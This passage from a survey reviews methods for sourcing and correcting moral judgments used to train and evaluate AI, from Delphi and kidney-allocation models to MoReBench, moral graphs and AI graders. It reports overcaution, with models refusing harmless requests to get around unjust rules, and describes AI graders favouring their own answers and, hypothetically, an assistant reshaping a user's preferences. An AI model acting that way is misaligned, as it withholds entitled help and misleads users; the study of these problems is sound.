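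Talat and colleagues' broadest argument is that societies form and revise their ethics through debate, and a model trained on past verdicts leaves no room for that debate. They call the result "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part or object. Nobody in particular holds the views such a model produces, so nobody has to defend them. They also reject the defence that Delphi only predicts people's judgments, because they think outputting "it's wrong" is a moral prescription.

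They suggest instead treating AI systems like seat belts, which protect people without any understanding of ethics. This works for a tool with a narrow purpose but is less helpful for a chatbot that has to respond when someone asks for help hiding a leak from a house buyer. Any response favours someone's interests, and the developers will have influenced it through their choice of training data, whether or not they call any of that data a moral label. The objection about debate seems more useful as a demand that developers publish their labels, say who supplied them, and give people a way to challenge them.

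### Delphi's shared prejudices

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model built on crowdsourced morality will be open to the "shared prejudices" of the crowdworkers. They add that Rawls later amended his method to let principles of justice correct people's judgments, though his 1951 article already allowed for this. They tried two corrections of their own.

Delphi-Hybrid combines Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the system collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole act, on reworded versions of it, and on its parts, such as "shooting a bear". It adds the verdicts that follow from the rules and marks the pairs that conflict. It then searches for the best set of verdicts that avoids these conflicts and returns the majority verdict in that set. This is a crude, automatic version of adjusting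 judgments and principles to each other.

The rules have limited influence. Delphi's verdicts on the whole act and its rewordings each count three times as much as a verdict from a rule. The researchers chose these weights because they worked best on development data. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult queries from the public and fell by 2.0% on Delphi's own data. Annotators supplied the correct answers for both sets, so if a rule corrected a prejudice that most annotators shared, the researchers would have counted the correction as a mistake.

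The researchers avoided this limitation in their test based on human rights by assuming that every group has every right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That moral premise did not come from their annotators, and measuring only Delphi's agreement with the annotators could not have revealed its bias against poor and homeless people.

They also corrected Delphi by collecting more labels on the topics where it did badly. They selected about 78,000 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about gender, race and other identities. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. After the model was trained on these labels as well, it contradicted 0.7% of statements about rights, down from 1.3%.

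The first dataset contained too few direct questions about these groups. When researchers asked such questions, again of crowdworkers, the answers were often better than the model's had been, so part of the original problem seems not to have been a prejudice that all crowdworkers shared. More labels can fill this kind of gap, but someone must first decide which groups to ask about.

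## 2018 to 2026: predicting what people would judge with more time, facts and impartiality

An operator who doubts a label can keep the annotator and estimate the verdict she would have given with more time, more facts or less bias. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an ambitious version of this idea in *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay on the website Arbital. He wanted a machine that could find the "right" answer to any question, because he could then ask it what a machine should do and build one that did it. He defined the right answer as the one he would reach himself, given enough thought and help.

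In his definition, Christiano gets a question and a few days to answer it. He may reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. He can also put any other question to an oracle, which immediately gives the answer he would have reached by spending the same few days on that question with the same help. Let J(Q) be the oracle's answer to a question Q, and R(Q, J) the answer he reaches when he can consult the oracle. The oracle gives his considered judgment if

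J(Q) = R(Q, J) for every question Q

so that more thought, with all his own best answers available, would change nothing. Christiano calls this state a reflective equilibrium. A mathematical theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided its answers can be partly random. In practice, very good prediction software would replace the oracle. It would predict his answer 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time he would do the work himself and add the result to the software's training data.

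Rawls used "considered judgment" for a verdict that competent people share and that nobody gives out of fear or for gain. Christiano's definition needs only one person and includes no test of impartiality. It also doesn't rule out a bad equilibrium. Suppose a man wonders whether mothers have a special duty to stay near their children. To decide, he asks the oracle whether he can trust his feeling that they do, and to decide whether to trust the feeling, he asks it whether they have the duty. He will agree with the oracle whether it answers yes to both questions or no to both, so both sets of answers satisfy the equation. Christiano notices a similar problem in chess, where a line of play that loops back on itself could receive any value.

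He also doubts that extra help benefits everyone. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. Christiano hopes adults have passed some threshold, because they know to ask how to approach a question. That seems plausible for chess, where anyone can check who won, but much less certain for ethics.

### Fast answers and slow answers

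In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested a much smaller part of the idea, which was whether software trained mostly on people's quick answers could predict the answer a person gives after careful thought. Careful answers are slow to produce. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a summary from Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford researchers, mentions labels that could each take five hours of deliberation and research.

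The researchers set two tasks. In one, people judged, without looking anything up, whether a quantity was below a given number, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether a statement by a politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. Each person gave a probability and could revise it twice.

| Task | Fast answer | Medium answer | Slow answer | Judgments | People |
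|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating quantities | 15 seconds | 60 seconds more | 180 seconds more | 18,577 | 619 |
| Checking political statements | 30 seconds | 90 seconds more | 360 seconds more | 7,974 | 594 |

Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People often started at 50% and became more confident in one direction as they thought, while answers that were confident from the start rarely changed much. Participants didn't have to use all their time, so some "slow" answers took less than 30 seconds.

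The software's predictions were only moderately good. The researchers measured error as the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the one the person gave. On the estimation task, always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138, and the best method reduced it to 0.098. When they removed 97% of the slow answers from the training data, the lowest error rose only to 0.112. This suggests that quick answers can replace most of the slow ones, although this was easier here because the two kinds of answer were so similar.

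That best method pooled people's answers to the same question, ignoring who was answering and what the question was about. It could not have predicted a careful answer to a question that nobody had yet considered, which is what a developer would need for new moral cases. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was probably poorly suited to testing such predictions and recommended tasks on which extra thought makes more difference.

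The researchers could tell that slow answers were better because both tasks had known answers. They had worked out the quantities themselves, and professional fact-checkers had ruled on the political statements. Moral questions have no such answer key, which also limited the laboratory studies of reflection.

Even when the correct answers are known, predicting people's careful judgments is different from finding the truth. The researchers tried a model that was given every correct answer and predicted that each person would give it with full confidence. Its error on the estimation task was 0.216, much higher than the error from always predicting 50%. Software that perfectly predicted people's careful moral judgments would repeat every mistake people still make after careful thought.

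### From 3 a.m. to an ideal observer

A kidney surgeon told researchers at Duke University about being woken at 3 a.m. because a car crash had killed a donor. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a model that predicts what such a surgeon would decide if he were informed, rational and impartial. They take this standard from Firth's ideal observer, but treat the observer's verdict only as evidence of what is right. The method has five steps:

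1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Merge duplicates, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the edited list with new participants.
3. Show people pairs of patients whose features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney. Participants may flip a coin instead, which helps to show which differences they consider too small to matter.
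4. Use machine learning to predict each person's choices from the patients' features.
5. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

The surgeon would still make the decision. If the corrected model's output matched his judgment, he could be more confident, and if it didn't, he would have a reason to stop and think or to consult the hospital's ethics committee.

The fifth step distinguishes this method from Delphi, which predicts only what people actually say. To estimate the effect of ignorance, researchers could give different participants no, some, moderate or much information about a case and compare their choices. For confusion, they could describe patients by three, six or nine features. Someone who gives a feature a lot of weight only when there are nine may be overwhelmed, or she may see a good reason to treat it differently in that context. For bias, they could remove features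 that people agree should not matter. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that they had not tested all of these suggestions.

### Would informed people reject the death penalty?

The model for correcting ignorance comes from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court. In 1972 he argued that most Americans did not know the facts they needed to judge the morality of the death penalty. He thought that if they knew those facts, they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that a 1976 study by Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar confirmed this hypothesis.

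Marshall's idea has an important advantage over agreement filters because it offers a way to detect errors that people share when they all lack the same fact. An agreement filter will keep their verdicts because they match, but an experimenter can supply the fact and see whether the verdicts change, without first finding a dissenter.

Using the result to correct labels is harder. Suppose 60% of uninformed people support the death penalty and 45% of a similar informed group do. The net change is 15 percentage points, but the experiment does not show whose minds the information would change. It might turn 15% of people against the penalty, or turn 25% against it and 10% in favour. An operator could use the average change to correct a poll, but would need to know more about each annotator to correct her label.

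The result also depends on which facts the experimenter supplies. Accurate details of wrongful convictions and of murders might push people in opposite directions on the death penalty. Someone who supports execution only as a deterrent should care about evidence that it does not deter, but someone who thinks murderers deserve to die could consistently ignore that evidence. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg partly allow for this by counting a judgment as improved only if the new information is relevant and the person sees it as relevant. This protects people from having someone else's priorities forced on them, but it also lets a prejudiced person dismiss a relevant fact.

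### One pair of patients

Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, give an example of a choice participants might face. Patient A is 34, has two dependents, and has a history of three alcoholic drinks a day. Patient B is 46, has one dependent, and has no history of drinking. To see how a correction for bias would work, suppose also that Patient B shares the participant's religion and Patient A does not.

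A simple model multiplies each difference between the patients by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that, for one participant, being 12 years younger is worth 0.6 in A's favour and the extra dependent is worth 0.4. The drinking counts 0.6 against A, and the difference in religion counts 0.8 against. The total score is −0.4, and the model converts it to a probability:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

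The participant will choose A about 40% of the time. The table shows what happens when the researchers set some of the weights to zero.

| Features that count | Score for A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Age, dependents, drinking, religion | −0.4 | 40% |
| Age, dependents, drinking | 0.4 | 60% |
| Age, drinking | 0 | 50% |
| Age, dependents | 1.0 | 73% |

Removing religion reverses the likely choice. Unlike agreement filters, this correction works even if every participant has the same religious bias, because the researchers compare people's choices with what people say should count, not with other people's choices.

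Hiding a feature from participants may not remove its influence. Postcodes, for example, correlate with race and wealth, so people who never learn a patient's race can still favour one race indirectly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would compare how often black and white patients get kidneys when their other features are equal, and correct for any remaining difference. This requires data on the attributes that the final model must not use.

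### Who decides that a feature is irrelevant?

In the team's preliminary surveys, the vast majority wanted to ignore a patient's religion, race, gender, sexual orientation, political views, wealth and use of state benefits. Nearly all said that urgency, waiting time, age and the likelihood of success should count. They disagreed more about mental health, criminal records and dependents. Removing dependents from the example turns a likely choice of Patient A into a toss-up.

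Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to help people apply their own standards, not impose standards they reject. But Skorburg and colleagues would update the models to match what people consistently say should count, which in practice means the consensus. The two aims conflict when someone sincerely believes that religion should matter. If the researchers remove religion from her model, they replace her judgment with the majority's instead of predicting what she would judge under better conditions. That may well be the right policy for a hospital, but justifying it requires the moral claim that her view is unfair.

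The method therefore corrects for prejudices that people say they reject. Many of the townspeople who condemn working mothers would say in a survey that the parent's sex should matter, so the researchers would keep that feature. In a slaveholding society, a survey might have led researchers to keep race. The correction works best when people reject a prejudice in principle but still act on it, which is common and well worth correcting.

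In 2021, Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed a different method, in which public attitudes are one input to a deliberation that also considers competing ethical principles. Policymakers could disregard attitudes that the deliberation cannot support. They discussed a survey in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Their method could remove a prejudice that most people endorse. It also gives more power to whoever chooses the principles and runs the deliberation, so those people would have to defend their choices openly.

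### People who change their answers

All these corrections assume that the researchers can tell a person's real view from their errors. The Duke team and its collaborators tested this in a 2024 study (Boerstler and colleagues) by asking people the same kidney questions repeatedly. They questioned 15 people in one experiment and 40 in another, over ten sessions in two weeks. Many participants changed their answers to some pairs, particularly those they found difficult.

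In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeated pairs harder to remember. On average, people departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Of the 1,410 people who started the study, the careless ones were probably more likely to drop out or fail a check, so the rate for ordinary annotators may be higher.

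These changes were more common on difficult pairs, among people who considered many features, and, to a smaller extent, among people who took longer to answer. Because they were not purely random lapses, asking each question several times and keeping the most common answer might not remove most of them. The link with answering time may exist because harder choices take longer, not because thinking makes people erratic. Even so, an operator can't treat a slow answer as the person's settled view.

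Some participants gradually relied on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These participants may have been tired and ignoring information they cared about, in which case their early answers are better, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are. Their choices are consistent with both explanations.

Instability also made people harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and the features they relied on than for people who were unusually stable in both. For the unstable group, models trained on one session usually became less accurate in later ones. A low error rate may therefore reflect a person's consistency rather than the model's success in predicting her considered judgment.

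### What people explained in interviews

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about the reasons for their choices between transplant patients. During the interview, four changed their minds about whether a feature of the patients mattered. One had said that a patient's ability to work after the transplant should be irrelevant, but while comparing two patients realised that working hours might indicate quality of life, and began to take them into account.

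This is awkward for a method that removes features people call irrelevant. The researchers would have listed working hours as a feature to remove and recorded the participant's later choice as a bias, although the participant saw it as a correction. People's choices can differ from what they say because the choice was prejudiced or because the general statement was hasty, and researchers have to ask for reasons to tell which.

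The interviews also show that a simple weighted sum can misrepresent someone, because ten of the 20 people used thresholds or other rules that a sum does not capture. One participant cared whether a patient had any dependents but did not want to weigh one child's loss against two children's. For this person, the extra dependent in the example would make no difference, though a patient with one dependent would still have an advantage over a patient with none. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to fit models more closely to individuals' decision rules, using the choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected.

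Six people were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answers. A correction that always produces a definite answer would misrepresent these people too. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that further training on human choices made language models agree with people more and express indecision more often, but they still misjudged when to express it. Most of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted developers to use it cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

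### Asking again after the consequences

Some researchers would rather wait for a person's later judgment than predict it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people to evaluate an AI system's answer immediately and again after they have seen its consequences. A seller who asked for help hiding a leak from a house buyer might approve of an evasive sentence at first and regret it after the buyer's ceiling collapsed. The later judgment would reflect facts that no annotator could have known at the start. But it would also reflect luck and self-interest, because the seller might have stayed satisfied if the buyer had never found out.

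*Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns a similar idea into a formal target called reflective endorsement. Whether a whole course of events meets this target depends on whether the person, with the preferences she has at the end, would have preferred some readily available change to it. The paper leaves open how to find this out. The answer also depends on the chosen end date, since a patient may resent a strict treatment after a week and be grateful for it after a year.

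A more serious difficulty is that the system may have influenced the preferences by which people judge it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes users refining and sometimes reconstructing their preferences as they experience the results of AI-supported decisions. If an assistant gradually persuaded a landlord that tenants exaggerate their hardships, by the end of the year he could sincerely endorse its advice about deposits. To count his endorsement as a correction, someone would have to show that the assistant had improved his judgment and not just changed it.

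*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that human preferences are evidence for alignment but not its final standard, since popularity would not make a discriminatory policy just. It suggests that language models could support a computational form of wide reflective equilibrium. A model could show the landlord the tenants' side and the principles he accepts elsewhere, then ask whether he still holds his view. He could then see and dispute the reasons for a proposed correction, which he could not do if an operator silently replaced his label with a prediction.

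## From 2024: philosophers, citizens and AI models as moral judges

Since 2024, researchers have tried using philosophers, members of the public and AI models as moral judges. Philosophers write down what good reasoning about a case should contain, and members of the public say which of two values is wiser. AI models grade answers, which costs far less than having people do it.

### Philosophers write the marking scheme

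*MoReBench* (2025) describes a test of moral reasoning from researchers at the University of Washington, New York University, the data company Scale AI and elsewhere. They recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, 64% of whom had a doctorate, and gave them dilemmas that an AI system might face. In one, a user wonders whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

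For each of 1,000 cases, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria that a good answer should meet or avoid, with weights from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert could edit or extend the list, and the research team then reviewed it. The final set had 23,018 criteria.

Unlike the ethicists who trained GenEth, these experts did not have to settle on a verdict. The researchers think many dilemmas have several defensible answers, so they wanted criteria that reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion. They tested the criteria on 30 cases. For each case, one group of experts wrote a good analysis in favour of one choice, and another group wrote one in favour of the other. The average scores were almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55.

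It is harder to tell how far the experts agree with one another. Two of them independently marked answers from three AI models, deciding 7,176 times whether an answer met a criterion. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were marking against existing lists of criteria, so the figure does not show whether two experts working separately would have written similar lists. Nor does it show whether they would weigh the criteria alike, since two philosophers can agree that an answer mentions the friend's feelings but disagree about how much those feelings matter. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that a program trained by one ethicist, such as the early medical adviser MedEthEx, can only approximate that ethicist, and that ethicists disagree about cases, principles and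 whole theories.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) divides moral competence into five tasks: noticing which features of a case matter, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and recognising what else one would need to know. Philosophers, members of the public and six language models answered the same 12 cases, and 586 people recruited online compared the answers in pairs. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. However, the researchers had picked the best answer to each case from each group, which may have narrowed any gap between the groups, and the raters were laypeople who might not notice what a philosopher does well.

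The raters did not agree strongly either. On average, 73% of them chose the more popular answer in a pair. But only eight or nine people judged each pair, and eight people choosing at random would produce an average majority of about 64%.

### Reasonable answers and coherent ones

Most tests of AI morality still compare a model's verdicts with an answer key. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 did this, using keys from crowdworkers, experts or others. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues prefer that approach because reasonable people disagree about morality, so any single key is open to dispute.

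In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay on his group's research, the philosopher Seth Lazar calls a response reasonable if it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range. This standard suits a developer whose users hold many different views, but requiring social acceptability again allows errors that a society shares. In 1740, a carefully argued defence of slavery was socially acceptable, while Benjamin Lay's attack on it may not have been.

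Lazar's group also tests whether a model's judgments are coherent, which requires no answer key. The researchers write seven versions of a statement in which some good or bad feature gets steadily larger, then repeatedly ask the model to choose between each version and an unrelated alternative. If a model favours saving ten lives over some other benefit, it should favour saving a hundred at least as often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model without the later stages of training. Lazar considers coherence essential for trusting a model in unfamiliar situations. That seems right, but Brandt's objection still applies, because a model could treat mothers worse than fathers and still be perfectly coherent.

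### Why anyone would want judgments based on principles

Rawls's 1951 rule against consciously applying ethical principles would have excluded much of what the philosophers wrote. *MoReBench* had experts state their considerations explicitly and, for another 150 examples, reason only within one theory, such as Kant's or Bentham's.

A developer can still reasonably want such judgments. Rawls worried about circular evidence for a theory, but a developer who wants good answers may not be testing a theory. Written criteria are also easier to challenge than labels. Suppose a philosopher writes that a good answer should "consider whether the mother's job harms her children". A reader can ask why there is no matching line about the father, but has nothing to question in the label "wrong". But the developer can't later use the criteria as independent support for the principles behind them.

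### AI models write marking schemes too

When the models answered the dilemmas in ordinary prose, even the best scored only about 60% to 75%. Zhu and Lazar (2026) considered this comparison unfair in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, because the philosophers had written lists of criteria and the models had written essays. They had models write lists for 100 of the cases and used an AI grader to check how many of the philosophers' points the lists covered.

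| Model | Score for its essays | Share of the philosophers' points in its lists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model | 53.5% | 86.2% |

Models can evidently list most of the considerations that philosophers find relevant. But the small model's lists covered more of them than Gemini's did, even though its essays were much worse. Perhaps a model can score well just by listing general considerations that apply to almost any dilemma.

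Zhu and Lazar also criticized the philosophers' criteria. Under the benchmark's rules, a criterion should describe something that most good answers would include, and should not depend on one line of argument. Two AI models judged that 44% of the criteria broke this rule. After the two models rewrote them, the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, because they bundled several demands into one. But the rule is also a kind of agreement filter. In the dispute over Christmas leave, everyone assumed that Peter, who has no children, had less to go home to. A perceptive philosopher might have written the criterion "asks what Christmas with his brother means to Peter". Most otherwise good answers would leave this out, so the criterion would break the rule. An editor might change it to "considers each nurse's family situation",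 and managers who shared the mistaken assumption would then pass.

### Citizens vote on which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman wanted to include ordinary people without losing the knowledge that some of them have. In an earlier project, members of the public had proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The resulting statements included "The AI should always do the right thing", which gives a chatbot very little guidance.

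The researchers recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when answering. One person might look for ways to let the girl make her own choice, while another might look for older people in her life who could help. If someone began with a slogan, the chatbot was to ask about choices they had made. It then summarised each person's answers on a "values card".

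Participants then read short stories, also by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers defined a new value as wiser if it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

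The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. A value scores highly if high-scoring values point to it. Suppose 40 people agree that value B is wiser than value A, and 10 agree that value C is wiser than value B. If the researchers counted votes, B would win by 40 to 10. PageRank passes B's score on to C, so with common settings C gets 47% of the total, B 34% and A 18%.

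In this way, relevant experience can carry more weight without anyone naming the experts in advance. The researchers found 60 interviews in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people voted, but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because only about 13 of the 60 interviews produced that value, and the researchers did this analysis for only one of the three questions.

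*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that who takes part, how to ask them and how to combine their answers are all moral decisions. The choice of PageRank illustrates this, since the method of counting decided the winner in the example with three values.

### What protects the "wiser" votes from shared error

The procedure gives some protection, because asking people about their own choices can get past slogans, and a story can show a voter something she had overlooked. About 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But the values of experienced people rise only if people without that experience recognise them as wise. In the town that condemns working mothers, a mother with a job far from home could contribute a card about supporting her choice. Her neighbours might then read about someone who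 moves from that value to putting the children first. Most would say that this person had become wiser, so the arrow would wrongly point from her value to theirs.

PageRank can make such a mistake worse. In the example, the 10 people who preferred C to B determined the result, so a prejudice shared by those 10 could outweigh 40 other votes.

The stories add another risk, because Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that they do not know how easily a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by writing stories in both directions for the same pair of values and checking how many people approve of both. Klingefjord and colleagues also accept that the method can go no further than human moral progress has gone. When participants saw where their values had ended up in the graph, 89% thought the position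 was fair, but the townspeople would probably have been just as satisfied with theirs.

### Keeping the spread of judgments

The Moral Dilemma Dataset in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and 51,776 judgments on them, or about 32 for each dilemma. The ETHICS researchers filtered by agreement, but Russo and colleagues keep the full spread of verdicts on every dilemma instead of choosing one. If 20 of 32 people think someone was wrong not to pay for a brother's degree, the dataset records that 62.5% thought so.

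The researchers put each dilemma to language models as many times as people had judged it. When nearly everyone agreed, the models' verdicts were divided in close to the same proportions as people's. When people were about evenly split, the GPT models were off by an average of 34 percentage points, which is like giving one verdict 84% of the time when half of the people gave it. The models also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 82% of those they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common.

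A developer who wants a chatbot to recognise contested questions needs data like this, which records even a lone dissenter as one vote in 32. But the spread of votes does not show which side is right, and if everyone shares a prejudice, the votes will show no disagreement.

### AI models as graders

Cost is a major reason for using AI graders. *MoReBench* tested several models on marking answers, and GPT-5 cost $156 while the open model GPT-oss-120b cost $1.91. GPT-5 matched the human experts only slightly better, so the benchmark used the cheaper model.

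An AI grader seems to meet most of Rawls's conditions, but the evidence is less favourable. It has more general knowledge than any human judge, does not get tired, and does not stand to gain or suffer from its verdict. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes work that presents AI advisers as emotionally detached and free of personal prejudice.

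AI graders often favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) reports that when models compared pairs of answers on a standard test, some overrated their own by as much as 90% relative to other graders, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found some self-preference in every one, as well as signs that graders also favour models from their own family. A model gains nothing when its answer wins, and in this respect it resembles the law students in Spamann's mock trial.

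Researchers can measure this bias only if they know how good the answers are. A grader that gives its own answer 8 points and a rival's 6 may simply have written the better answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the grader's score with a "gold" judgment from a more trustworthy source. If the gold score is 7, the grader has overrated its own answer by a point. Without gold judgments on moral questions, it is much harder to tell a grader's moral bias from a real difference in quality.

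Irrelevant material can distract models too. Kilov and colleagues found that three of their six models were worse than the public at noticing morally relevant features among irrelevant details. Lazar reports that in a later test with 1,000 cases, distractions hardly affected which features models identified, so this weakness may have largely disappeared. But Zhu and Lazar cite research in which irrelevant emotional material shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Both findings can hold if such material changes how a model weighs features but not which ones it identifies. Rawls's requirement that judges be calm may matter more for AI graders than for people, since experiments found that unrelated disgust had almost no effect on human judgments.

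Models also learn the mistakes in human text. *A moral Turing test* reports that two older models, like people, accepted diverting a trolley more readily than pushing someone into its path. A modern model has presumably absorbed some prejudices that nobody has yet recognised.

Using several models helps only a little if they all learned from similar text. When Russo and colleagues pooled the verdicts of many models, the average distance from human opinion fell from 25 percentage points for the best single models to 22. A hundred runs of one model are even less independent because they all share the same training.

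### AI advice against an ethicist's

People often rate AI moral advice highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to undergraduates' without knowing who had written them. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues in reply that the writing style explains this preference.

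*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times's column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They considered the AI's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and saw no significant difference in nuance.

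Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns during training. They used 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one sample of his writing to make the styles similar. Readers who did not know the source chose the AI's advice 57% of the time. Eleven members of a panel of ethics scholars and clergy made the same comparison and chose the AI's advice 55.5% of the time. With so few judges, that result is compatible with a true preference anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

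In a further experiment with 642 people, knowing the source of advice affected which advice they preferred. Before seeing any advice, participants chose a human expert 73% of the time. When they could read both pieces of advice, 53% favoured the human's with labels and 46% did without them.

These studies show that AI advice can satisfy readers at least as well as a respected ethicist's, but not that it is morally better, because the readers may share the error that the advice should correct.

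### Who supplies the laboratories' judgments

Commercial laboratories combine human and AI judges. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a small group of paid contractors usually compares answers, following instructions from an even smaller group of company employees. In the constitutional approach, the developer writes principles, and a model applies them to make most of the comparisons used in training.

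Lazar gives a more recent account of three laboratories. Anthropic has replaced its early list of principles with a much longer document that underlies the behaviour of its model, Claude, and leaves more room for open-ended moral reasoning. OpenAI trains its models on a specification that Lazar finds more legalistic. Google does not publish its approach. The account does not cover who writes these documents, how the companies choose the writers, or whose moral judgments they consult.

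It matters who writes a model's specification, because that one document can affect every answer the model gives. Lazar's group tested whether models would help users get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not refusal was justified. Grok models, from Elon Musk's company xAI, helped with many requests of both kinds, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar thinks OpenAI's specification probably caused its models' refusals. OpenAI has funded some of his work, so self-interest is unlikely to explain this criticism.

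If he is right, a few authors' view of obedience shaped the answer given to everyone who asked such a question, and checking whether annotators agreed would not have revealed this. A laboratory could make its choice of judges easier to assess by publishing who wrote and reviewed the document, which affected groups they heard from, and what they stood to gain. Employees who own shares would have trouble meeting Rawls's condition that judges not stand to gain from their judgments, at least when deciding how often a model should refuse a paying customer.
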